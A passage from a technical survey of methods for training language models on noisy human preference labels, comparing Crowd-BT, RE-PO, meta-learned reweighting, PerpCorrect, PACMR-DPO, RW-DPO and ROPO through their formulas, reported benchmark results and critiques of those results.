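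When two scores are far apart, the probability that annotator k picks the better object is close to η_k, so labels on clear pairs indicate how reliable the annotator is, even if no pair is labeled twice. Chen and colleagues simulated 4,000 labels on 100 objects from annotators with an average reliability of 0.667. With one label on each of 4,000 pairs, Crowd-BT ranked at best 95.5% of object pairs correctly, compared with 84.9% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With 20 labels on each of only 200 pairs, the figures were 81.0% and 74.9%.

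Spreading the labels out worked because each object appeared in about 80 comparisons. A response in a preference dataset often appears in only one.

The formula also gives each recorded label the same probability if every score changes sign and every η becomes 1 − η. The data therefore fit two explanations equally well, that most annotators are right or that most are wrong and the true ranking is reversed. Which one the algorithm finds depends on its starting point.

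Chen and colleagues simulated this too, with an average reliability of 0.333. When the algorithm initially assumed that all annotators were perfect, it ranked only 10.9% of object pairs correctly. When they instead estimated each annotator's starting reliability from five pairs with known answers, it ranked 89.7% correctly. The two figures add up to almost 100%, as they should if one ranking is roughly the reverse of the other.

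The gain on real data was small. In a task where 624 people judged which of two texts was harder to read, Crowd-BT reached 69.8% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The researchers knew that these annotators were mostly good, so there was less to correct.

### How RE-PO weights a label

In *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025), Cao, Xu and colleagues replaced Crowd-BT's table of scores with a language model. They renamed the method RE-PO when the paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR as *RE-PO* (2026).

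Every label has a hidden variable z, which is 1 if the label matches the "collective preference" and 0 if it doesn't. The annotator's reliability η is the probability that z is 1. Let p be the language model's current probability for the recorded label, which is σ(m) for DPO. In the E-step, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the label is correct:

$$w=\frac{\eta\,p}{\eta\,p+(1-\eta)(1-p)}$$

The odds that a label is correct, w/(1 − w), equal the model's odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by η/(1 − η), where η is the annotator's reliability. A label from an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 therefore multiplies the model's odds by 9.

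The M-step then trains the language model with w as a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RE\text{-}PO}=-w\log p-(1-w)\log(1-p)$$

This is label smoothing with a different target for each label. The loss is lowest at p = w, and its gradient weight is w − p, compared with 1 − p for DPO. The table shows both for a reliability of 0.9.

| Model's probability for the recorded label, p | Probability that the label is correct, w | RE-PO gradient weight | DPO gradient weight |
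|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

When p = 1 − η, the two odds cancel and w is exactly one half. A label from this annotator is therefore more likely wrong than right when the model assigns it a probability below 10%. For an annotator with a reliability of 0.6, the threshold is 40%.

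RE-PO reverses the direction of an update only if the annotator's reliability is below 0.5. When reliability is above 0.5, the update still moves the model towards the recorded label, but a suspect label gets very little weight. At p = 0.05, for example, the target of 0.32 favours the reversed label, but the model already gives that label a higher probability than the target does. The update therefore moves the model towards the recorded label, with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.95. Cao and colleagues are not quite right, then, to write that when w approaches 0, the second term of the loss "flips the optimization direction toward the true preference".

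If training recalculates w at every step, the gradient w − p is the same as UDPO's at the same flip rate. For a dataset with a single annotator, the difference from UDPO is that RE-PO re-estimates the flip rate during training.

Even a small weight on a wrong label can compound over several rounds. If the mislabelled pair resembles nothing else in the data and training reaches its target in each round, the model's odds for the recorded label grow ninefold per round. Its probability for that label then rises from 5% to 32%, 81% and 97%. Only correct labels on similar pairs can prevent this, so RE-PO, like rDPO, depends on the model generalising from one pair to another.

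### Updating the annotators

The M-step also sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of that person's labels. If an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 has provided four labels, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, the labels' weights average 0.72, which becomes the new reliability. The turning point for this person's labels rises from 10% to 28%, so in the next round they get less weight at the same model probability.

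Recalculating all the weights after every update would require a pass through the whole dataset. The practical version uses only the current mini-batch and moves each reliability part of the way towards the new average:

$$\eta_k\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\eta_k+\alpha\,\bar w_k$$

where w̄_k is the average weight of annotator k's labels in the batch. With α = 0.1, the annotator in the example would go from 0.9 to 0.88. Cao and colleagues measured an average increase in training time of about 11%.

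DPO training starts with the model equal to the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every p is 0.5. Every weight then equals the annotator's starting reliability. At this point RE-PO is the same as cDPO, and averaging the weights gives the starting reliability again. The estimates can only become informative once the model has learned to distinguish some responses.

RE-PO also works with other losses, by turning the difference between the loss for the reversed label and the loss for the recorded one into a probability:

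$$p=\sigma\big(\mathcal{L}(\text{reversed})-\mathcal{L}(\text{recorded})\big)$$

For DPO, this recovers σ(m). For IPO, the variant with a squared loss, it gives σ(2h/β), where h is the margin before scaling by β. With a fully trusted label, the RE-PO loss is −log σ(2h/β), which keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas IPO's own loss rises again once the margin passes a fixed target. Taken literally, this formula makes the robust version of IPO closer to DPO than to IPO, so any gain over IPO could come partly from the change of loss.

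### A convergence proof that assumes the true preferences

Cao and colleagues prove that the full loop converges to each annotator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated (p equals the true preference probability for every pair) and that these probabilities are not all 50%. Once every p is known, the only unknown in each annotator's likelihood is their reliability, and the likelihood has a single peak as a function of it.

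In the earlier example, where response A gets 70% of the recorded labels, the loop finds a reliability of 90% if the model's preference for A is fixed at 75%, and 70% if it is fixed at 100%. Both pairs of values appear in the table that illustrated the identification problem. The theorem only shows that the loop can find the reliability when the preference is given.

Developers don't have a model of the true preferences. A model trained on noisy labels may learn the recorded preference of 70%, and the loop would then estimate that the labels are 100% reliable and treat every one as correct. A model with its preferences backwards would lead the loop to estimate a reliability of 10% for an annotator who is right 90% of the time. Training would then reverse that person's labels and strengthen the model's error, which is a case of confirmation bias. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned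 starting model can be a problem for the method.

Joint training can still partly estimate annotators' reliability, for the same reason that Crowd-BT could. If labels match the model only 80% of the time even on the clearest pairs, a reliability of about 80% explains the data better than real disagreement does. But this works only if people would be nearly unanimous on those pairs and annotators make as many errors on them as on others. If errors cluster in close pairs, the estimated reliability would be too high for those pairs, where it matters most. The model can also learn an error that most annotators share, such as a preference for responses with broken links, which makes the annotators who commit it look reliable.

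To check the theorem, Cao and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on copies of UltraFeedback with controlled amounts of injected noise. They measured each copy's "true" reliability against labels from GPT-4o, and RE-PO's estimate followed it closely. In a second test with two simulated annotators, the estimate for the unaltered copy stayed stable while the estimate for the other fell as its noise increased.

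This is decent evidence that the estimator works when its assumptions hold. However, the experimenters gave each copy a single noise rate, as the estimator's assumptions require, and the language model had a good source to learn from in the unaltered copy. A wrong label also counts as correct if UltraFeedback's AI judge and GPT-4o make the same error.

### Benchmark results

The main experiments used two instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and responses that these models had generated to UltraFeedback prompts, ranked by reward models rather than people. Cao and colleagues trained with the DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO losses. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. CPO adds a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response.

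The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The win rates are adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Loss | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, RE-PO | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 46.9 |
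| CPO | 26.3 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 40.1 |

RE-PO improved all eight results, which would be unlikely by chance. It also improved all eight on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, by 0.5 to 5.4 points. But RE-PO starts out as label smoothing, and these comparisons are only with the original losses, so part of the gain may come from softer targets in general rather than from identifying incorrect labels.

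The largest gain, 7.0 points for DPO on Mistral-7B, depends on one choice of settings. Cao and colleagues repeated that run with other starting reliabilities:

| Starting reliability | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Gain over DPO | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 30.9 | 2.4 | 12.3 |
| 0.90 | 35.5 | 7.0 | 14.7 |
| 0.75 | 31.1 | 2.6 | 12.4 |
| 0.55 | 31.4 | 2.9 | 11.8 |

Cao and colleagues explain the peak at 0.9 as a balance between trusting noisy labels too much and learning too slowly. The other three starting reliabilities range from almost perfect to almost random, yet their scores are within half a point of one another. A gradual decline on either side of the peak would fit the explanation better. On Arena-Hard, none of the three improved on plain DPO's score of 12.4.

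The update rate α had a similar effect. The chosen value, 0.1, gave the best length-controlled score, and the other four values gave gains of 1.6 to 4.9 points over DPO. At α = 0.001 and 0.01, the win rate without length adjustment was 27.8% and 27.2%, slightly below DPO's 28.6%. Cao and colleagues used the best settings from these comparisons in their main experiments, so the 7-point gain is partly the result of choosing settings by their scores on the test itself. It is more reasonable to expect a gain of two to three points over DPO on this model.

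They also looked at individual labels that the trained Mistral model gave low weights. In one pair, the prompt asks for the topic of a text about a South Korean film, given only as a number. Both responses begin with the correct number and add an explanation, but the chosen one then invents more problems and answers some of them wrongly. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct. In a second pair, whose label has a weight of 1.1%, the chosen response also goes off track, answering a question about a pronoun and then continuing with a long list of unrelated sentences.

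Both labels do look wrong, but both chosen responses are also very long, which may have helped lower the weights. If the reliability was still around 0.9, a weight of 3.7% requires a margin of about −5.5. DPO sums log-probabilities over all the tokens of a response, and these runs multiplied the sum by only 0.01, so two short responses could hardly produce such a margin. The lowest weights may therefore go mostly to pairs with a long response, and a wrongly labeled pair of short responses could keep a weight close to 0.9.

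### MultiPref: 227 real annotators

The UltraFeedback datasets do not identify annotators, so RE-PO treated all their labels as coming from one annotator. To test RE-PO with a separate reliability for each annotator, Cao and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, describes it as 10,461 pairs with four annotations each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers. The dataset had 227 annotators.

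With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the judge, RE-PO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 30.2% to 32.9% for Mistral-7B and from 36.3% to 40.4% for Llama-3-8B. These gains are similar to those on UltraFeedback with a single reliability estimate. But the two experiments used different data, so comparing them can't show how much the separate reliability estimates added.

Most of the estimated reliabilities were close to 1, with a tail of clearly lower values. The tail remained when the starting value changed from 0.80 to 0.99, so it doesn't just reflect the starting assumption. The main group moved closer to 1 as the starting value rose, although under the theorem the starting value shouldn't matter. This probably happened because the model gave the two responses in many pairs similar probabilities of being preferred, which keeps a label's weight close to the reliability used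 to calculate it.

The tail may consist of careless annotators, or of careful ones with unusual tastes. Cao and colleagues aim for a single collective preference and accept that structured disagreement is equivalent to noise for that goal. An annotator who consistently prefers short answers when most others prefer long ones would get a low reliability even without making mistakes. Treating each label as either correct or wrong also cannot account for ties, and *ResponseRank* found that 26.32% of MultiPref annotations were ties after removing pairs with very long texts.

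Huang, Zong and colleagues criticise DPO in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* for treating pairs with high annotator disagreement the same way as unanimous ones. RE-PO uses such disagreement only indirectly. Its E-step combines one annotator's reliability with the model's probability and leaves out the other three annotators' labels for the same pair, which matter only through their effect on the model.

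Suppose that three annotators prefer A and one prefers B, that each has a reliability of 0.9, and that the model gives A and B equal probability. RE-PO gives all four labels a weight of 0.9, including the one for B. The Dawid-Skene calculation puts the probability that B is the right answer at only 1.2%. But it assumes that every pair has one right answer, so if a quarter of people really do prefer B, it would discard a correct label as almost certainly wrong.

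## Learning sample weights with a small trusted set, or without one

RE-PO evaluates every label with a model trained on those same labels, so it has no independent data to correct the model's mistakes. A few hundred verified pairs could provide that correction. They are too few to train a good model, but they may be enough to measure whether giving some noisy pairs more weight than others makes the model better or worse.

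### How two-level reweighting works

Meta-learned reweighting uses this measurement in a two-level training procedure. The inner step trains the model on noisy pairs, multiplying each pair's loss by a weight. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the model's loss on the trusted pairs.

The procedure begins with a trial update on a batch of N noisy pairs. If ω stands for the model's parameters, α for the learning rate, and vᵢ and ℓᵢ for the weight and loss of pair i, the trial update is

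$$\hat\omega=\omega-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i v_i\,\nabla\ell_i(\omega)$$

The loss on the trusted pairs, L_T, then depends on the weights through this update:

$$\frac{\partial L_T(\hat\omega)}{\partial v_i}=-\frac{\alpha}{N}\;\nabla L_T(\hat\omega)\cdot\nabla\ell_i(\omega)$$

If pair i pushes the parameters in the same direction as the trusted pairs, the product of the two gradients is positive, and a larger weight lowers the trusted loss. A pair that resembles a trusted one but has a flipped label pushes the parameters the other way, so its weight falls. The algorithm then discards the trial update and makes a real one with the new weights.

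A separate gradient for every pair would take too much memory in a language model. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* instead shifts the parameters slightly forwards and backwards along the gradient from the trusted pairs and records how much each pair's loss changes. A few hundred trusted pairs are also too few to determine tens of thousands of separate weights, so a small network calculates each weight from the difference and the sum of DPO's implied rewards for the two responses.

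The same paper works out what the weights should be. Let q be the share of recorded labels that favour response A, and let g_A and g_B be the weights on labels for A and for B. With unlimited data, weighted DPO learns the margin

$$m=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\log\frac{g_A}{g_B}$$

In the example where A gets 70% of the recorded labels, the correct weights depend on the true preference. If 70% of people truly prefer A, labels for A and B should have equal weight. If 75% do, labels for A should have 1.29 times the weight of labels for B, and if everybody does, labels for B should have zero weight. Trusted labels can show which of these cases holds, so a trusted set avoids the identification problem.

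The proof requires trusted examples of every kind of pair, and a weight that can vary freely from one kind to another. A set of 256 pairs is far too small to cover every kind. If none of them contains a broken web link, for example, the outer step gets little signal to reduce the weight of labels that favour broken links. The verifiers also decide what counts as the true preference, so on contested pairs the trusted set may just replace the annotators' taste with the verifiers'.

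### PerpCorrect: using clean pairs to find flipped ones

An older method uses verified pairs more directly. *Perplexity-Aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PerpCorrect, which detects wrong labels from the perplexities of the two responses and then reverses them. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model finds a text:

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)\right)$$

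where |y| is the number of tokens. A model that has learned people's preferences should usually find the better response more predictable. If the chosen response has a much higher perplexity than the rejected one, the label is probably wrong. An ordinary model's perplexity says more about how common a text is than about how much people like it, which is why PerpCorrect first tunes its model on clean validation pairs.

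The summed log-probabilities that RE-PO takes from DPO can be extreme just because a response is long. Perplexity avoids this because it is an average over tokens. But a fluent false answer can have low perplexity, and annotators may have preferred it for its fluency.

### What the trusted pairs have to represent

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) applied two-level reweighting to reward models trained on 155,577 votes from Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two AI models. The method needs a "target dataset", a small and highly curated set that represents the domain in which the model should do well. This set therefore needs good labels and prompts that resemble the intended use.

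Their two target sets meet these conditions to different degrees. The first covers science, mathematics and coding, with 6,796 pairs each for setting the weights and for testing. Its labels come from annotators with a relevant degree or experience in software engineering, and from pairs in which only one solution is mathematically correct. The second, Expert, has 3,000 pairs for setting the weights and 547 for testing. It consists of Arena votes on prompts chosen for being sophisticated and specialised, which selects for difficult questions rather than accurate votes.

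If the target labels contain the same errors as the training labels, both sets show a 70% preference for A, and the formula for the ideal weights gives equal weights. A target set like Expert can therefore help a model specialise, or remove noise that the target set doesn't share, but it can't correct errors that all Arena voters make.

Driss and colleagues also lengthened the trial update, calculating how the weights affect the target loss over 5–10% of a training run instead of one step. Looking only a step or so ahead gave much worse results, which they suggest may explain some earlier failures of reweighting.

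With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on all the Arena votes, the learned weights reduced the test loss on the science set from 0.663 to 0.557. Guessing would give 0.693. The probability the model typically assigned to the correct label rose from about 52% to 57%. Much of this gain probably came from giving more weight to votes on scientific and coding questions. A low weight can mean that a label is wrong or that the pair is off-topic, and the test loss doesn't separate the two.

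A test with bot votes is closer to data cleaning. The researchers mixed ordinary votes with up to 10,000 that Arena had flagged as automated or adversarial, and used Expert as the target. Unweighted training performed worse when the share of bot votes was high. Reweighting restored performance in almost all cases and lowered the weights of the bot votes. These errors are real rather than created by flipping labels, although bot votes may also be recognizable from their prompts.

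Reweighting also made AI labels more useful. Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with the human votes 68% of the time, labelled 110,000 pairs. In ordinary training, adding these labels to 45,000 human votes did not improve on using the human votes alone, but with learned weights the mixture gave the lowest loss.

For a developer with few verified labels, the most useful experiment concerns how to spend them. Driss and colleagues started with 33,000 human votes and added between a quarter and all of the 6,796 science pairs. They used these pairs for ordinary training, for setting the weights, or for both, with 250 pairs setting the weights and the rest going into training. The split had the lowest test loss at every budget. So the last 250 verified pairs were worth more as a check on the other data than as extra training examples. (Every method also used 100 separate pairs to decide when to stop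 training.)

They support this with a theorem about linear regression in which the training labels are wrong for half of the possible inputs. An algorithm that tried every subset of a fixed size below half the data and kept the one with the lowest target loss would very probably select only correct labels, even with two target examples. But the theorem assumes that wrong labels are off by an enormous amount, so a single one ruins the fit. A wrong preference label can only be reversed, so it is much harder to notice.

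Reweighting requires several complete training runs, and it offered the best trade-off between loss and computing only after at least four. Developers can do these runs on a small model, because weights learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. A simple formula that calculates weights from text embeddings also improved the larger models, including when it was applied to votes it had not seen before.

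The outer step doesn't need labels for individual pairs. In another experiment, Driss and colleagues set the weights so that the reward model's average scores would rank the AI models that wrote the responses in the same order as Arena's votes did. Over nine tests on held-out AI models, the median rank correlation rose from 0.83 without weights to 0.95 with them. The target ranking came from the votes themselves, which nobody had verified. Adding up thousands of votes averages out careless clicks, but a bias that most voters share would remain in the ranking.

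### Replacing the trusted set with the model's own choices

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* takes its outer signal from individual noisy pairs. Its method, PACMR-DPO, keeps the two levels but replaces the trusted labels with the model's own choices, used as pseudo-labels.

After each trial update, the model compares the two responses in a sample of training pairs, without using the recorded labels. If it gives one response a probability of at least 60%, that response becomes the pseudo-label, and the method drops the other pairs. A translation system then rewords the prompt by translating it into Chinese and back into English, leaving the responses unchanged. The outer loss measures how well the model predicts its own pseudo-label when given the reworded prompt. Minimizing this loss therefore favors sample weights that make the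 model's choices more consistent, whether or not those choices are right.

The researchers checked the pseudo-labels on TL;DR and on Anthropic's HH data, using the original labels as the correct answers.

| Data | Confidence threshold | Pairs kept | Pseudo-labels correct | Same choice after translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 55% | 85.3% | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| TL;DR | 60% | 70.9% | 82.7% | 94.1% |
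| TL;DR | 70% | 45.2% | 88.1% | 97.8% |
| HH | 55% | 76.7% | 71.5% | 94.6% |
| HH | 60% | 56.3% | 75.6% | 97.2% |
| HH | 70% | 27.7% | 83.6% | 98.5% |

The accuracies in this table come from a model trained on the data without added flips. That model is better than the one that produces pseudo-labels during noisy training, so the accuracies can't show whether pseudo-labels repeat errors in the recorded labels.

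Even so, they show that consistency gives little warning of an error, because a model that is wrong about a pair is usually still wrong about it after translation. At the 60% threshold on HH, 24.4% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, but the model changed its choice after translation for only 2.8% of the pairs, so at least 88% of the wrong pseudo-labels must have stayed the same. On TL;DR, at least 65% did.

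Label errors can also easily get into the pseudo-labels. Every margin starts at zero, so no pair passes the threshold at first, and the weighting network initially gives every pair a weight of 0.5. The first updates are therefore ordinary DPO on the noisy labels at half strength, and the first pseudo-labels come from what the model learned in those updates. If the errors are random, the model's choices may be more accurate than the labels, but the model will copy errors that annotators share, such as the preference for broken links. Rewording the prompt doesn't change the links, because they are in the responses.

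The learned weights are a more direct test under noise, because the experimenters knew which labels they had flipped. The last column below shows the flipped pairs' share of the total weight, calculated from the flip rate and the average weights.

| Data | Labels flipped | Average weight, unflipped | Average weight, flipped | Flipped share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
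| TL;DR | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% |
| TL;DR | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
| HH | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
| HH | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% |
| HH | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% |

The method halves the influence of flipped labels on TL;DR with 20% flips, but hardly distinguishes them from the other labels on HH with 40% flips. Cleaning is therefore least effective on the noisier data, where it is most needed, as one would expect if the pseudo-labels get worse along with the labels. The flips in both cases are random, which is the easiest kind of label error for a model to overcome by learning from the correct labels.

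### Does it match a real trusted set?

The researchers also trained a version with their small trusted sets, which three language models had checked. Another version had no outer step and used the model's probability for the recorded label, σ(m), as a fixed weight. GPT-5.1 compared each Llama-2-7B model's answers with those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. The table gives the percentage of wins.

| Data and flip rate | rDPO | Fixed weight | Trusted set | Pseudo-labels |
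|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 45.4 | 55.0 | 52.8 | 61.6 |
| TL;DR, 30% | 53.6 | 61.5 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| TL;DR, 40% | 52.4 | 49.4 | 62.6 | 61.1 |
| HH, 20% | 44.5 | 62.6 | 58.9 | 65.1 |
| HH, 30% | 49.9 | 63.9 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| HH, 40% | 41.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 40.6 |

Many comparisons were ties, so a method with a win rate below 50% can still have beaten DPO more often than it lost. In the bottom row, the pseudo-label version won 40.6% of comparisons and lost 16.6%.

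In four of the six rows, the pseudo-label version and the trusted-set version are within two points of each other. The pseudo-label version did clearly better in the two rows with 20% flips. There is no obvious reason why guessed labels should be a better guide than verified ones when there is less noise, so chance in training may explain the difference. On TL;DR with 20% flips, the pseudo-label version's win rate was 61.6% with a confidence threshold of 60%, but fell to 54.6% with a threshold of 55% and 50.9% with a threshold of 70%. Every result comes from a single random seed, and the researchers chose the 60% threshold after seeing these win rates.

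The fixed weight deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. Multiplying DPO's gradient weight, σ(−m), by a weight of σ(m), treated as a constant, gives σ(m)σ(−m), the gradient weight of the sigmoid loss that Nishimori and colleagues used. PACMR-DPO's weighting network starts from this rule, so the method tolerates random flips before it learns any weights. Learning the weights then improved results considerably in two of the six rows, TL;DR with 40% flips and HH with 30%, and by less or not at all in the other four.

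### Reliability-weighted DPO: a penalty for distrusting a label

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, dropped the outer step altogether. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each pair its own unknown reliability wᵢ, between 0 and 1, and estimates it together with the language model by minimising

$$\sum_i\Big[-\log\big(w_i\,\sigma(m_i)+(1-w_i)\,\sigma(-m_i)\big)+P(w_i)\Big]$$

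The first part is FA-DPO's loss with a flip rate of 1 − wᵢ. FA-DPO calculates that rate from features such as length, whereas RW-DPO lets it take any value for each pair. The penalty P is needed because, without it, the best reliability for any pair with a negative margin would be 0, and training would reverse every label that conflicts with the model's preference, however slightly.

The penalty sets a price for distrusting a label. With u = −log w, it is

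$$P(w)=\begin{cases}\lambda u-\dfrac{u^2}{2a}, & u\le a\lambda\\[2mm] \dfrac{a\lambda^2}{2}, & u>a\lambda\end{cases}$$

The penalty is zero at full trust (w = 1, u = 0). As trust falls, the penalty rises at a rate of λ at first, then more slowly, and eventually stops rising, so a complete reversal has a finite penalty. Pairs that the model agrees with, or contradicts only mildly, keep a reliability of exactly 1.

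Margins grow during training, so a fixed penalty would flag more and more pairs. RW-DPO avoids this by dividing each margin by a measure of how widely the margins spread, similar to a standard deviation. Developers then choose a threshold for how many of these units the model must contradict a label by before the label's reliability falls. A second constant sets the point where the penalty stops rising, which determines whether labels can be reversed. With the settings from the language-model experiments, repeated updates at a fixed margin give the following values.

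| Margin, in units of spread | Reliability |
|---|---|
| −0.85 or higher | 1 |
| −1 | 0.90 |
| −2 | 0.64 |
| −3 | 0.57 |
| extremely negative | 0.54 |

Since only a reliability below 0.5 reverses a label, these settings never do so. In practice they make RW-DPO a soft filter.

The cut of 0.85 came from a single run with 20% of labels flipped. Cuts of 0.85, 1 and 1.25 gave validation losses of 0.615, 0.619 and 0.617, so the exact value hardly mattered in that range, although a cut of 0.5 did much worse, at 0.773. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues chose the constants using validation pairs with clean labels, so a method that trains without a trusted set can still need one for tuning.

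They also calculated how much a single label can reveal. If a pair's true margin m is known and its label is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible guess about whether it was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|m|). That is 12% at a margin of 2 and close to 50% for an evenly matched pair. Finding every flip among 20,000 pairs would require a margin of about 10 on every pair, which means near-unanimous preferences. No choice of penalty can overcome this limit, because the data don't contain the information needed to identify the flips.

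Their proof that RW-DPO finds the clearer flips assumes that an initial DPO fit already points in roughly the right direction. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail when flips depend on the content of the pair, even if only a minority of labels are wrong. The wrong labels then pull the initial model towards a different preference, and RW-DPO stays near that preference. The proof covers a simple linear model, not the settings they used for language models.

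### Results on UltraFeedback

Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. A separate reward model compared its answers with those of a DPO model trained on the unflipped labels, and ties counted as half a win. The win rates below are averages over three runs.

| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO, given the true rate | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO | Flips that RW-DPO flagged | Flags that were flips |
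|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | 53.8% | 52.8% | – | – |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 31% | 24% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 31% | 40% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 30% | 50% |

Only the first row tests the method on the dataset's own noise, where RW-DPO gained 2.8 points over DPO, one point less than PLC-DPO did. The other rows look more impressive because a model trained with 30% of its labels flipped still beat DPO on unflipped data.

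Better detection of wrong labels can't explain much of this. RW-DPO left about 70% of the flipped labels at full reliability, and at least half of the pairs it flagged had not been flipped. PLC-DPO did no better than chance, since 30% of its total correction fell on flipped pairs when 30% of labels were flipped. Yet its win rates were about the same as RW-DPO's.

RW-DPO also did not learn the original preferences more accurately than DPO. With 30% of pairs flipped, it ranked 61.2% of unflipped test pairs correctly, while DPO ranked 65.3% correctly. Conservative DPO had the highest accuracy, 66.9%, but the lowest win rate, 29.9%. RW-DPO's answers still scored better with the judge, despite its lower accuracy. Part of the benefit may come from limiting the influence of pairs that strongly contradict the model, whether or not their labels are correct.

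## Filtering by training loss: one model alone, or two that check each other

RW-DPO gives pairs with suspect labels less weight, whereas a filter removes them. Filters usually use the small-loss criterion, which keeps the pairs with the lowest training loss and drops those with the highest. The loss −log σ(m) falls as the margin m rises, so this rule keeps the pairs where the model's ranking agrees most strongly with the label.

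Filtering by training loss is circular, because the model learned from the same labels it is used to check. Whether the filter works depends on what the model learns first.

### Why a low loss can point to a correct label

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained small image classifiers on real data and on data with random labels or random inputs. They ran one pass of training from each of 100 random starting points. On real data, the networks got many images right every time or wrong every time, while on random data the examples differed much less in difficulty. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones.

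Earlier work on deep linear networks partly explains this. As *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes it, these networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and memorise noise late in training. The paper notes that for ordinary networks, the finding came from experiments and had no rigorous explanation.

A randomly flipped label fits no pattern, so early in training the model usually predicts the true preference and the flipped label has a high loss. Later the model may memorise the flipped label, which lowers its loss, so filtering has to happen before then.

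When many annotators share an error, such as the preference for broken links, the model can learn it as a pattern, so the wrong labels can have a low loss from early in training. The correct labels, from the few people who clicked on the links, would then have a high loss.

### ROPO: one model removes a fixed share

*ROPO* alternates between training a language model and filtering its data. It gives every pair a weight between 0 and 1, fixes the sum of the weights, and minimises the weighted loss over both the weights and the model. For a given model, the best weights are 1 for the pairs with the lowest losses and 0 for the rest. In the main experiments, the filter removed 20% of the pairs.

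The paper proves that this process converges, because neither step can raise the weighted loss. But discarding a correct label that contradicts the model's prediction also lowers the weighted loss, so convergence doesn't mean that the filter has identified the incorrect labels.

Ordinary DPO is a poor basis for the filter when preferences are mild. Suppose that 60% of people prefer response A and that 30% of labels are flipped. A perfectly trained DPO model would learn the recorded preference for A, which is 54%, so a label for A would have a loss of 0.62 and a label for B a loss of 0.78. An error of more than four percentage points can reverse the order of the two losses, and a model partway through training could easily be off by that much.

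ROPO's loss adds a noise-tolerant term to DPO's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ROPO}=\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[-\log\sigma(m)+\alpha\,\sigma(-m)\Big]$$

The added term is the sigmoid loss that Nishimori and colleagues also used, and α sets how much it contributes to the total loss. With the paper's choice of α = 14, the gradient weight is largest when the model is almost undecided and falls when the model strongly contradicts the label. The table compares this weight with those of DPO and Hölder-DPO, which is described below. The scales differ, so values are comparable only within a row.

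| Loss | Margin +2 | Margin 0 | Margin −2 | Margin −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.0003 |

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on the TL;DR summaries and looked at the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. Flipped labels made up about 34% of these pairs with DPO and 60% with ROPO, so 40% of ROPO's highest-loss pairs had not been flipped. ROPO's improvement over DPO must come from training, in which it fits fewer of the flipped labels. It can't come from the formula used to rank the pairs, because both losses fall steadily as the margin rises and so rank the pairs identically for a given model.

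Filtering also discards prompts, so ROPO replaces some of what it removes. For each removed pair, the model generates new responses to the prompt. ROPO pairs each new response with each of the two original ones, always labels the original as better, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the data. This assumes that even the worse original response is better than the model's new ones.

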